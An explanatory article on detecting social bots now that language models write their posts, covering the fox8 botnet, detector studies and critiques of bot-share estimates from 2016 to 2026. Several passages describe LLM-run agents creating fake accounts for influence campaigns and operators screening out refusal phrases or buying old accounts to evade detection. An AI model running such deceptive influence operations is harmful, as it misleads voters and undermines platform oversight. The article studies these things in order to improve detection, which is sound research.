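The bots in the Rome election posted quotations and never answered replies. A language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes text in response to instructions, can write a different post for each of a thousand accounts and reply to anyone, in many languages and at any hour, for very little money. This weakens detectors that rely on the wording of posts much more than those that look at when accounts post, how old they are or what they have in common.

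### Which signs disappear and which remain

*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists the signs that early detectors looked for: very frequent posting, new accounts that follow far more people than follow them, repetitive text, tightly connected groups, and few mutual connections. A language model removes the repetition. It also removes the clumsy grammar that helped Sentimetrix find its first bots in the DARPA challenge, and it lets a bot hold a conversation.

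Other signs depend on how the operator runs the accounts, so better writing doesn't change them. Accounts controlled by one program may still post in the same minutes. They usually have to promote the same website or politician for the operator to gain anything. Many will have joined the platform recently. They may also share infrastructure, such as servers or phone numbers, though usually only the platform can see this.

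Operators can disguise these signs too, but this takes more work, some of which software now does. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into campaigns that US intelligence and cybersecurity experts traced to Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms. The groups reportedly used Chinese open models to build agents, programs that carry out a task without constant instructions. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages.

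One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an election. A researcher looking for accounts that all support one politician would have missed that network. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it was testing how people could misuse language models. Its co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and the agents' comments were not very successful at increasing engagement. Operators can buy old accounts to get, for example, the five years of history that a language model can't give a new account, though the risk that a bought account won't work is apparently high.

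Outsiders can occasionally look for shared infrastructure as well. An unconfirmed story from October 2026 claimed that Ukrainian strikes on data centres of the Russian company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims involving the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK, and found no notable decline in activity. This is evidence against the story, but it doesn't show that the accounts belong to people, since bots could have been running from servers elsewhere.

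Detecting AI-written text is also different from detecting bots. If the retired teacher asks a chatbot to polish her evening replies, a perfect text detector would flag them, even though she chose what to say and when to post. A bot that only retweets people posts no AI-written text, so the same detector would miss it.

### The fox8 botnet

The best-known bots run by language models are the 1,140 Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer described in 2023. They called the network "fox8", after one of the websites it promoted. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a summary of the study by their laboratory, the Observatory on Social Media, reports that the accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, added stolen images, and replied to and retweeted each other. The accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites and posted harmful comments.

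The operator's carelessness exposed the bots. ChatGPT refuses some requests, and at the time its refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model". The bots' software evidently published whatever the model returned, so some refusals appeared as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase and found about 12,000 tweets from 9,000 accounts. Many of these accounts belonged to people quoting or joking about ChatGPT. To separate the botnet from these people, the researchers looked for links to the same few websites, then checked the accounts by hand.

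Comparing the accounts with each other would also have exposed the network, because they interacted so much among themselves. Programs that try to recognise AI-written text could not tell the bots from human accounts, and Botometer also did poorly. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) cite the fox8 study as evidence that detectors like Botometer are ineffective against sophisticated bots that use AI. Menczer, one of Botometer's makers, is a co-author of that paper.

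The number 1,140 is a poor guide to how many such bots existed. Suppose a careless operator's software publishes a refusal once in every 1,000 posts. The fox8 bots have about 131 tweets each in the published data, and an account with that many posts would have a 12% chance of containing a refusal, so the search would miss 88% of such accounts. It would also miss operators who check posts for such phrases before publishing them, or who use a model that seldom refuses. The search therefore finds operators who let refusals through, and they are probably careless in other ways too, so a detector that recognises the fox8 bots may have learned to recognise signs of carelessness.

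Researchers kept finding bots through similar mistakes by their operators. In DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024), the researcher Elise Thomas says she confirmed her suspicions about a group of at least several dozen pro-Trump accounts on X by looking for "refusals and confessions". *digital yard signs*, a Clemson University report on another network that tried to influence the 2024 US election, counts at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, and notes that few large campaigns of this kind had been identified and studied in depth. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked instructions and repeated passages to work out how an AI-driven influence campaign produced its texts, so some operators were still making these mistakes.

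Platforms can see sign-ins and registrations, so they don't have to wait for a mistake in the text. Wannenmacher (2026), in *KI-Kommentare täuschten Zustimmung vor* ("AI comments simulated approval"), reports the removal of more than a thousand Instagram accounts in a commercial network that used automated comments to make posts look popular. The removal shows that such networks can be caught, but an outsider can't tell how many similar accounts the platform missed.

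### Were the test bots real?

Researchers who want to test a detector on bots run by careful operators have no confirmed examples, so they either use fox8 or make bots themselves. Four studies from 2026 show what each choice can establish: Trokhymovych and colleagues; Wang, Lin and colleagues (*TRACE-Bot*); *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*; and Grimme (*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, PLOS ONE, November).

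| Study | Real bots in the tests | Bots or posts made by researchers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trokhymovych and colleagues | fox8 | AI messages imitating Reddit and Telegram users | AUC of 0.72 for single fox8 messages and 0.99 for fox8 accounts |
| Wang and colleagues | fox8 | BotSim-24, a simulated social network | 98.5% accuracy on fox8 and 97.5% on BotSim-24 |
| *Account-History Features* | Twitter bots from 2017–18, before ChatGPT | The same bots with altered text | AUC of 0.98 from account history and 0.83 from text |
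| Grimme | None confirmed | GPT messages planted among real posts | The method recovered the planted campaigns |

Only fox8 offers real bots that are known to have used a modern language model, and two of the four studies depend on it.

### From one message to a whole account

A single post contains little evidence of whether a language model wrote it. Trokhymovych and colleagues tried to create better training examples by imitating real people as a malicious operator might. They started with 73,521 messages by 6,326 users in 17 languages. For each user, one language model wrote a short description based on up to ten past conversations. Another model received this description and the discussion the user had joined, then wrote a message in the user's place. In half of the conditions, it also saw the user's five most similar past discussions. This produced about 264,000 pairs of one real message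 and one imitation.

The researchers trained detectors on these pairs. The best had an AUC of 0.97 on imitations of users it had not seen before. On single messages from fox8, which was not used in training, the best AUC was only 0.72. Detectors trained on other researchers' synthetic text did worse on fox8, including one that had an AUC above 0.99 on the kind of text it was trained on but 0.62 on fox8. A high score on text that researchers generated themselves is therefore poor evidence that a detector works on real bots.

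Averaging the scores of all an account's messages raised the best AUC on fox8 from 0.72 to 0.99, and averaging 20 messages per account gave about 0.97. Averaging helps because a detector's mistakes on different messages partly cancel out. If the mistakes were independent and the scores followed bell curves with the same spread, 20 messages would give an AUC above 0.99. The measured 0.97 is a little lower, perhaps because some people regularly write in a way that the detector mistakes for a model's.

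This is the best evidence that text can still reveal a real botnet, since the detector was not trained on fox8. But Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that fox8 predates today's better models and consists of bots that had revealed themselves. Their tests suggest detection will get harder. The best detector's AUC on single messages fell from 0.978 to 0.961 when a larger model wrote the imitations, and from 0.986 to 0.953 when the model could see how the user had answered in similar discussions. The drops are small, but the larger model was already well behind the best available in 2026.

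Averaging also assumes that a bot's posts are mostly AI-written and a person's mostly are not. An operator could lower a bot's average by mixing generated posts with copied ones. ChatGPT was only months old when Yang and Menczer collected the fox8 accounts, so few of the people they used for comparison will have relied on it heavily. Many people now write with such tools, and the fox8 test can't show how often the detector would flag them. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector to ban accounts automatically.

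### Profiles and account history

Wang and colleagues' detector, TRACE-Bot, combines several kinds of evidence. A small language model, GPT-2, processes the profile's text. A second network receives numbers from the profile, scores from two programs that recognise AI-written text, and a string of letters recording whether each tweet was original, a retweet or a reply, much like digital DNA. The researchers compress this string like a computer file, and a repetitive string shrinks more than a varied one.

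The researchers trained TRACE-Bot on 60% of the fox8 data and tested it on 20%, which was 228 bots and 228 humans. Judging by the reported precision and recall, it missed three bots and wrongly flagged four people. A version that used only profile data also made seven mistakes, and on the simulated bots it did better than the full system, with 99% accuracy against 97.5%. Using only the string of actions, accuracy was 88% on fox8 but 55% on the simulation, where guessing would give 50%. Using only the scores for AI-written text, it was about 80% on both.

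It is surprising that profiles are enough, since Botometer also used them and did poorly. One reason is that TRACE-Bot trained on other members of the same botnet. Another may be the age of the human accounts, which came from four collections that researchers had labelled by 2019. None of these accounts could have joined Twitter after that year, so any fox8 account that did could be recognised as a bot from its creation date alone. TRACE-Bot receives that date. Wang and colleagues did not test whether it uses this clue, but the risk is the same as with the people who tweeted "earthquake".

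The origin of these human accounts could also affect the 96% accuracy that Qiao and colleagues reported on fox8, because they trained on 13 older collections that may include some of the same people.

Even if the error rates did carry over, they would be too high for searching a whole platform. Mistaking four of 228 people for bots is a false positive rate of 1.8%. If one account in a hundred were a bot of this kind, only about 36% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

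*Account-History Features* makes the strongest case for detecting bots without analyzing what they write. It used a random forest with 24 features, such as the account's age, follower count, daily posting rate and the digits in its name, and had an AUC of 0.977 on 2,432 accounts. Adding 12 features from the profile description and one tweet raised the AUC only to 0.981.

The study then imitated a language model in two ways without running one. In the milder test, a program removed surplus links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters from the bots' tweets, which lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. In the harsher test, it replaced the bots' text features with values drawn from those of humans, and the AUC fell to 0.466, no better than guessing. The classifier that used account history necessarily stayed at 0.981 in both tests, because they altered only the text. The tests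 show that the history features don't depend on wording, but they didn't cover operators who buy old accounts, as IntelEye did.

The people in the collection were also unusual. Twitter had verified 46% of them, at a time when it gave its badge mainly to public figures, and a typical human account had nearly 10,000 followers. It is much easier to tell a new bot from a celebrity than from an ordinary user. Since late 2022 anyone has been able to pay for a badge, so having one is now a much weaker sign that an account is human. Account history is probably still more useful than text for detecting bots, but this study is a poor guide to how much more useful it is on X today.

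### From messages to campaigns

Grimme asked whether a topic was attracting more AI-written messages than usual, instead of trying to classify each message correctly. He had GPT write messages, planted them in real streams of posts, and scored every message with several detectors. He combined the scores by time, by user and by topic. The combined scores showed clear traces of the planted campaigns.

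A detector that often misjudges individual messages can still reveal a large campaign. Suppose it catches 60% of AI-written messages and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In an ordinary hour with 1,000 human messages on a topic, it flags about 100, and chance will rarely move that number by more than 20. If a campaign adds 100 AI-written messages in one hour, the detector flags about 160. Nobody can tell which of the 160 are AI-written, but the increase is obvious. If the campaign adds only five messages an hour, the total rises by about three, which is too few to distinguish from chance variation.

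Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) had already concluded in *Lost in Transformation* that weak classifiers can reveal a campaign if it spreads a lot of artificial content at the same time. An operator who spread the same number of posts over several months would be much harder to find.

A jump in flagged messages can also happen without a campaign. If the detector wrongly flags 16% of human messages about a new law because people paste in official language, it will flag 160 of every 1,000 messages people write. Planted messages can't be used to measure how often this happens in real debates.

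Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. That is plausible, given the networks others had found by then. But nobody knows which of those posts a language model wrote, so the election data can't confirm the method's accuracy. Some of the increase could also have come from ordinary people who had started writing with AI.

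All of these detectors face the further problem that an operator can deliberately adapt to them.

### The loss of data

Yang and Menczer found fox8 just before searches like theirs became too expensive for most academics. Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API. Its academic programme had let approved researchers download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Wired reported in March that the new packages for large customers would start at $42,000 a month. A smaller package, introduced soon afterwards, cost $5,000 a month for one million tweets. The 2017 version of Botometer used up to 300 tweets per account, so a million tweets would cover about 3,300 accounts, compared with the 14 million that Varol's group had scored.

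Botometer stopped scoring accounts live that summer. The damage to research went beyond Botometer, because detectors need recent examples. Of the newer studies, *Account-History Features* and the one by Wang and colleagues used existing datasets. Trokhymovych and colleagues took their Reddit data from an archive that ends in October 2018 and exported Telegram chats by hand. They note that platforms are making it harder to get anything beyond the text of posts. This pushes researchers to rely more on text, which is becoming less informative.

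The European Union has tried to restore some access by law. Its Digital Services Act lets eligible researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, but to get internal data, they need a national regulator to approve them and their project. Researchers have been able to apply for this approval since 29 October 2025.

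Platforms' internal data, such as sign-in records, could help show whether one person or many people run a group of coordinated accounts. But platforms can object that sharing this data would expose trade secrets or weaken their security, and sign-in records are also among the most private information they hold.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X put unnecessary barriers in the way of researchers seeking public data and its terms forbade them to collect it themselves. The Commission is therefore prepared to enforce researchers' legal right to data, but the law had done little for bot detection by late 2026. Wang and colleagues, Trokhymovych and colleagues, and *Account-History Features* did not use any data obtained under it.

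### Labels and proof of personhood

A platform can also require accounts to disclose that they are automated. The automation labels on X and Reddit take little effort to add, and they make it easy for researchers to exclude the bots that carry them from a study. Since July 2019, California law has prohibited using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. But operators who want to deceive people have a strong reason to leave the label off. Labels may even help these operators if users come to assume that unlabeled accounts belong to people.

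Proof of personhood means asking for evidence that a human holds the account and, ideally, that each person holds only one. X's selfie and fingerprint checks are a mild form. The company World goes further by scanning people's irises and issuing a credential they can use elsewhere without giving their name. These checks don't depend on how well a bot writes, so better language models don't weaken them the way they weaken text detectors.

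The main drawback of these checks is the burden on genuine users, who have to trust a company with a scan of their face or eyes, or at least trust the device that makes it. Some people can't complete the check because they lack a suitable phone or have a disability. Others, such as dissidents, may be afraid to try, even if the company promises not to store their identity. Requiring a payment is less intrusive but proves much less. The Commission's fine against X also covered its paid blue badge, which the Commission considered deceptive because X did not meaningfully verify who was behind an account.

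Passing a check is also weak evidence of how an account will be used afterwards. The teacher would pass, and her scheduling service would continue to post twenty articles a day. Someone else could pass and then rent the account to an operator who uses a language model to write every post. The operator would still have to find and pay a real person for each account.

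## How much of political conversation comes from bots, and what do they spread?

Most of what the public has heard about bots in politics comes from a few studies of Twitter between 2016 and 2018. Researchers collected tweets about an election or a referendum, used a rule to decide which accounts were bots, and looked at how much those accounts posted and who shared it. How far the results can be trusted depends on how many human accounts the rule would mislabel as bots.

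### One-fifth of the tweets about the 2016 US election

The best-known figure comes from *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion* (2016), by Bessi and Ferrara. They used 23 hashtags and keywords to collect 20.7 million tweets, posted by nearly 2.8 million accounts between 16 September and 21 October 2016. Twitter's limits kept them from scoring every account, so they ran BotOrNot, an early version of Botometer, on the 50,000 most active ones, with a threshold of 0.5. It flagged 7,183 accounts as bots, classed 40,163 as human and left 2,654 undecided. The flagged accounts had posted 2.3 million tweets.

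Bessi and Ferrara then assumed that the other 2.7 million accounts contained about the same share of bots. From this they estimated that at least 400,000 bots had posted 3.8 million tweets, or 19% of the conversation, and newspapers quoted these totals. More than 98% of those bots are among the accounts that nobody scored. The assumption is hard to defend because the scored accounts were the most active 2%, not a random sample. It also implies, oddly, that the bots posted fewer than ten tweets each, on average, in about a month. The accounts that BotOrNot flagged posted 11% of all the tweets.

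Even the 11% includes tweets by any people whom BotOrNot flagged by mistake. Of the accounts that received a verdict, it flagged 15.2%. Here is the true share of bots among them, using the correction for false positives and assuming a recall of 89%:

| False positive rate | Corrected share of bots among the most active accounts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 15% | 0.2% |

Nobody measured the false positive rate for this group. Its members averaged about 250 tweets about the election in a month, and Varol and colleagues found that their classifier tended to misclassify very active people who retweet a lot as bots. A false positive rate of 10% or more is therefore quite plausible, and at that rate the one-fifth figure would not hold.

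Bessi and Ferrara argue that raising their threshold of 0.5 would change little because most scores lay between 0.2 and 0.5. But raising it would affect the accounts just above 0.5, not the ones below. They also checked the few hundred highest-scoring accounts and recognised no news agencies or party accounts. This rules out one kind of mistake among those accounts, but it doesn't show how many of the other flagged accounts belonged to enthusiastic people.

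Among accounts that clearly supported one candidate in the 2016 US presidential election, BotOrNot flagged 11% of Trump's supporters and 8% of Clinton's as likely bots. The flagged Trump supporters posted almost nothing negative about him, which could make his support look more positive than it was. People replied to other people about ten times as often as to flagged accounts, but retweeted both at about the same rate.

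Bessi and Ferrara take the retweets as evidence that bots were very effective at spreading information. Another explanation is that many of the flagged accounts were people, whom others would retweet at the normal rate. Bots better explain the shortage of replies, although people who mostly retweet would also get few replies.

### Fifty tweets a day

For *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (2016), Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley collected 18.9 million tweets with election hashtags from 1 to 9 November 2016. They used a posting threshold rather than a classifier, counting an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 of these tweets a day, or 450 over the nine days. The 4,160 accounts that met the threshold, out of 3.7 million, posted 17.9% of the tweets.

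The two studies attribute nearly a fifth of the tweets to very different numbers of bots, 400,000 accounts in one and about 4,000 in the other. Their percentages match by coincidence, so this result does not confirm the 19%.

The rule of 50 tweets a day also flags so few accounts that a small share of very active people could badly distort its count of bots. If one person in a thousand cares enough about an election to retweet 50 posts a day in its last week, the rule would flag 3,700 people and no bots. Kollanyi and colleagues concede that extremely active people could tweet this often and that the flagged accounts are probably not all bots.

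Some of these accounts were almost certainly automated. The 20 most active averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, or nearly one a minute, day and night. They posted 234,000 tweets, 1.2% of the total. The 100 most active averaged about 500 a day and posted 2.4% of the total. Automation very likely accounts for one or two percent of the tweets, and any higher estimate depends on how much one believes a person can tweet. The rule also misses every bot that posts less often, such as the retired teacher's account, which posts twenty scheduled articles a day.

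The study is also known for finding that highly active accounts posted about five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one. But pro-Trump hashtags were nearly three times as common as pro-Clinton ones overall. Highly active accounts posted 23% of the tweets that used only pro-Trump hashtags and 14% of those that used only pro-Clinton ones, a real difference but a much smaller one than five to one suggests. Kollanyi and colleagues also noticed that these accounts posted much less after Election Day and concluded that programmers had switched off their bots, but excited human supporters would also have posted less once the election was over.

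### The accounts that vanished after the Brexit vote

Marco Bastos and Dan Mercea, of City, University of London, found bots by accident while mapping opinions about Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. They noticed that over 5% of the accounts that had tweeted about the referendum had disappeared from Twitter after the vote, far more than they had seen in similar projects.

Bastos and Mercea (2019), in *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*, examined about 10 million tweets by more than 800,000 accounts from the two weeks before and after the Brexit referendum on 23 June 2016. They looked for accounts that had vanished and had several other traits of bots, such as a recent creation date, a username without ordinary words, and a high ratio of retweets to original tweets. They found 13,493 such accounts, about 1.7% of the total.

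An account can vanish for reasons unrelated to automation. Bastos and Mercea (2018) acknowledge in *The Public Accountability of Social Platforms* that at least two of the 13,493 vanished accounts belonged to known people. One belonged to a local campaigner for the UK Independence Party, and the other to the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos, whom Twitter banned in July 2016 after users he had encouraged harassed an actress.

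Unlike the studies of the US election, this one had an independent check. Twitter said it had removed 71% of the accounts for breaking its spam policies. That is much better evidence that software ran them than a high bot score, though it isn't proof, since people can also spam by hand. Nobody has explained the other 29%. Some may be bots whose operator deleted them, and some may be people who left Twitter after the campaign.

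The accounts mostly retweeted. One part of the network passed on tweets by ordinary active users, many of them associated with the Leave campaign, and another part passed on tweets by other bots. Much of the material was what Bastos and Mercea call hyperpartisan news, which was one-sided, partly tabloid in style, and soon forgotten, but not necessarily false. The bots could set off a small or medium-sized chain of retweets in a fraction of the time active users needed.

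Nevertheless, Bastos and Mercea found no evidence that the bots had substantively altered the debate on Twitter, and the bots' activity was minor by every measure the study used. False positives don't weaken this conclusion, because removing people wrongly flagged as bots would make the bots' part even smaller. Counting bots that stayed online after the vote could make it larger. More than 250 news articles reported the study, and members of Parliament cited it in a debate on Russian interference, although it had not identified who ran the accounts or traced them to Russia.

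### Do bots spread false news?

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, in *The spread of fake news by social bots*, analysed 14 million tweets that shared 400,000 claims during and after the 2016 US campaign. They reported that the accounts most active in spreading misinformation were significantly more likely to be bots. Bots were especially active early on, before a claim went viral, and tended to direct it at influential users, and people then retweeted the bots' posts.

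When a journal published the study in 2018, the study's title used "low-credibility content" instead of "fake news". The new term is more accurate because the researchers classified articles by the website they came from, without checking each one. According to the published version, likely bots made up 6% of the accounts and posted 31% of the tweets that linked to low-credibility articles.

Both percentages come from Botometer, so the same doubts apply to them. With a false positive rate of 5% and a recall of 89%, a flagged share of 6% would mean that only about 1% of the accounts were bots. The high scores among the busiest spreaders are also weaker evidence of bots than they seem, because a detector that tends to flag very active people will tend to flag the busiest spreaders of any content.

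The evidence on timing is stronger because it doesn't rely only on the bot score. Some accounts shared articles within seconds of publication, before anyone could have read them. Software probably posted those tweets, although some of it may have been run by the websites or by loyal readers using a scheduling service.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers followed about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people had tweeted between 2006 and 2017 and that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. False stories spread further and faster than true ones, and people were 70% more likely to retweet them. The researchers had first removed the accounts that a bot detector flagged. When they put those accounts back, true and false stories both spread faster, by about the same amount, and the gap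 between them remained. They concluded that false news spread faster than true news because of people.

False positives do little to weaken this result. If the detector had mistaken thousands of people for bots, the comparison without those accounts would be unreliable, but the gap also appears when every account is included. Missed bots are a bigger worry, but they could explain the gap only if they spread false stories much more than true ones, and the bots that the detector found did not.

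The two studies need not conflict, because one is about who shares dubious articles and the other is about why false stories spread further than true ones. Suppose people retweet a true story 1,000 times and a false one 1,700 times, and bots add another 20% to each, for totals of 1,200 and 2,040. Bots then account for a sixth of the false story's retweets, perhaps including the earliest ones, so they helped to spread it. But the false story gets 1.7 times as many retweets as the true one with or without bots.

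The studies also tracked different material. Shao and colleagues followed articles from unreliable websites, which can be true and which fact-checkers mostly never review, while Vosoughi and colleagues followed stories that had been fact-checked. The first study covered less than a year around one unusual election, and the second covered eleven years.

Neither study shows what would have happened without the bots. Deleting a bot's retweets from a dataset does not remove the retweets by people who saw the story only because of the bot, so Vosoughi and colleagues can't rule out that bots helped some false stories start spreading. In the data of Shao and colleagues, bots shared articles early that later became popular. The bots may have made those articles popular, or they may have been programmed to pick articles from sites whose readers share a lot.

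Bots may spread falsehoods that their operators did not choose. *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* describes an experiment in which researchers released simple bots designed to be politically neutral. After several months of interacting with other accounts, the bots had begun to post low-credibility information because they passed on content they came across.

### From the margins in Catalonia

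A bot can post a lot without many people seeing it, so some researchers have examined bots' positions in the network of retweets and replies. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) studied nearly 4 million tweets by almost a million accounts around the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017. They found that bots were at the edges of the network and targeted influential people on both sides. The bots sent violent and inflammatory messages to supporters of independence in particular.

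In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (2021), González-Bailón and De Domenico compared bots with other kinds of account during the same referendum and the "yellow vest" protests in France. Verified accounts, such as those of news organisations and politicians, were considerably more visible than unverified bots. The bots received more attention than unverified human accounts.

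De Domenico worked on both papers, and their findings are compatible. A bot can send a message to an influential person, but its reach depends on whether that person passes it on. Separating verified from unverified accounts also helps avoid mistaking newspapers for bots, since a newspaper that tweets its articles automatically can get a high bot score. Counting such newspapers as bots would make bots seem more central to political debates than they are.

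The comparison with ordinary people is less certain. If the detector wrongly flagged very active people as bots, the "bots" would attract more attention than average even if the real bots attracted none. Such errors matter much less for the gap between bots and verified accounts, because no plausible number of them would make the "bots" look less visible than they were.

The claim about inflammatory messages has a similar weakness. Detectors tend to flag angry people who tweet all day, so the results may wrongly attribute their messages to bots.

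Broniatowski and colleagues (2018), in *Weaponized Health Communication*, partly avoided the problem by using lists of known Russian trolls that Congress and the press had published. They compared how often these trolls and other groups of accounts tweeted about vaccines between 2014 and 2017. The trolls tweeted about vaccines more often than average users and took both sides, apparently to make the argument worse. Accounts that spread spam and malware tended to oppose vaccines.

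The result about the trolls doesn't depend on a bot score, so a false positive rate like Botometer's can't undermine it. But trolls are people, and the finding is more about Russian propaganda than automation. A high rate of tweeting also doesn't show that anyone read the tweets.

### Elections since 2024

After X restricted access to its data, researchers could not easily repeat the 2016 studies for the 2024 US election. Some looked for networks of coordinated accounts instead. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity in the Run-Up to the 2024 U.S. Election*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2025) compared what accounts shared on X, Facebook and Telegram. They found groups that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media across Telegram and X, and others that pushed partisan and conspiratorial content.

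This is more specific than a percentage of bots, and other researchers can check each group. It doesn't show how much of the whole debate the groups produced, and some groups could be made up of committed people rather than bots. Clemson University researchers traced posts to one network in the same election, and the number of those posts was less than 1% of the number of tweets that Kollanyi and colleagues collected in nine days of 2016.

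Some researchers now ask whether bots influence which subjects come up in political conversation, which political scientists call agenda-building. A campaign that gets candidates to talk about crime instead of wages has achieved something even if nobody changes their mind about crime. Phillip Arceneaux and Josh Anderson discussed their study of bots' part in campaign communication during Ohio's 2022 midterms in *Bots, Algorithms, and Political Narratives*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Stats + Stories. When asked what a social bot is, Arceneaux began with airlines' customer-service chatbots, a much broader notion of a bot than the one in the 2016 studies.

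Research on agenda-building usually relies on the order of events. If flagged accounts tweet about petrol prices on Monday and a candidate brings up the subject on Tuesday, the bots may have prompted the candidate, or the bots and the candidate may both have been reacting to Monday's news. A convincing study has to account for the news and test whether candidates influence the bots.

False positives are a bigger problem here than in a simple count of bots. If most of the flagged accounts belonged to local activists, the same data would show a campaign working as it should, with voters getting a candidate to address their concerns.

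### A quarter of the replies in Georgia

On the night before the November 2026 midterms, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported on Cyabra's analysis of Georgia's race for governor. Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation, said that during periods including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classed as inauthentic. Hundreds of the accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other in the same conversations. They attacked both candidates. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts, where they were or what they wanted.

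"As many as" refers to the worst periods, not to the whole campaign. The figure is a share of replies, so readers can infer little from it about the share of accounts. "Inauthentic" may also include accounts that people run by hand. The claim is almost impossible to judge without an error rate, which WSB-TV does not give.

Flagged accounts could post a quarter of the replies even if there were no fake accounts. Detectors tend to flag the most talkative people. If a detector wrongly flagged ten people out of 100, and those ten replied three times each while the other 90 replied once, the flagged accounts would post 30 of the 120 replies, or 25%.

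During a debate, replies posted within seconds of each other are also weak evidence of coordination. If a popular post receives 600 replies in ten minutes, that is an average of one a second. The evidence would be much stronger if the same accounts kept appearing together, in quiet conversations as well as busy ones.

Cyabra may still be right, since running such accounts has become very cheap and a close race for governor is a likely target. But its report shows only that the company's detector flagged many replies, and a reader can't tell whether the true share was 25% or 2%.

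### Did drone strikes silence Russian bots?

In October 2026, the story that Ukrainian drone strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots quickly reached national leaders. Ukraine's president said there were now fewer bots, and Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers*.

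The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to filter automated visits. It showed that traffic from "verified bots" on one of Yandex's networks had fallen to almost nothing on 11 October. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* ("Sand in the gears of the disinformation machine?"), explains that the chart counts visits to websites by automated programs whose operators Cloudflare has verified. Yandex runs a search engine, and its web crawlers stopped when its data centres burned.

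So the fall was real, but it had nothing to do with accounts on X or Facebook. A secret propaganda operation would be unlikely to register its software with Cloudflare. In *Aus brennenden Rechenzentren in Russland wird kein Bot-Ausfall bei der AfD* ("Burning data centres in Russia don't mean a bot outage at the AfD"), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) checked Cloudflare's figures for the whole of Russia and found no clear decline even in this kind of traffic. Reuter adds that Cloudflare probably misses many social bots because they imitate people.

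The rest of the evidence was anecdotal. Deilmann (2026), in *Gekaufte Mehrheit* ("Bought majority"), mentions a data expert who saw accounts of supposed Trump supporters and EU sceptics fall "terribly quiet", while others noticed less applause for well-known trolls. Anyone who watches thousands of accounts will find some that have recently gone quiet, particularly when looking for them. Deilmann accepts that these observations prove nothing, and points out that many networks serving the Kremlin operate from outside Russia.

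A proper test would take accounts that researchers had linked to Russia before the strikes and compare how much they posted in the days before and after the strikes. It would do the same for similar accounts with no link to Russia. Graphika's search for a drop in viral claims came closer to this than the chart did, and it found no notable drop. Holnburger argues that outsiders can't produce such figures quickly, because platforms often reject requests for data and the procedures for getting it are slow.

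### What platforms and prosecutors can add

Platforms and investigators can often see who registered an account and from where. Ferrara notes in *Bots, elections, and social media* that outside researchers have struggled to identify who was behind most campaigns, with Russia's interference in the 2016 US election a notable exception. In that case, official investigators had evidence that tweets alone could not provide.

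Twitter searched its records for accounts that had some link to Russia and had tweeted automatically about the US election between September and mid-November 2016. One sign of a link was enough, such as a Russian phone number, a name in Cyrillic letters or one login from Russia. In October 2017, Twitter told the US Senate that it had found 36,746 such accounts, which had posted 1.4 million tweets, or 0.74% of all tweets about the election. It later raised the number of accounts to about 50,000.

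This is compatible with Bessi and Ferrara's 19%, because they counted bots regardless of who ran them. Twitter found less than 1% using a very broad definition of "Russian", so anyone who took the 19% as the scale of Russian interference greatly overestimated it.

Twitter also knew how often the tweets had appeared on people's screens, which outside researchers never know. The Russian-linked tweets received about 0.33% of all views of election tweets, so on average they had less than half the audience of the average election tweet. All the estimates of bots' share of tweets may therefore exaggerate their share of what people saw.

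Prosecutors can identify fake accounts without relying on bot scores. In July 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators had used the domains to create email addresses for registering the accounts, many of which posed as Americans. The department traced the software to an employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT. This evidence established that the accounts were fake, that software helped to run them, and who was responsible, but not how many Americans read them.

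Platforms' internal data sometimes show that supposed bots are people. 95.5 WSB's *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (October 2026) reported that the Spamouflage campaign was active before the midterms. In 2023, Meta had removed 7,704 of the campaign's Facebook accounts and linked the campaign to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The accounts posted during Beijing office hours, with breaks for lunch and supper. Their posts were repetitive enough to pass easily for a program's, but Meta's description suggests that employees were working in shifts.

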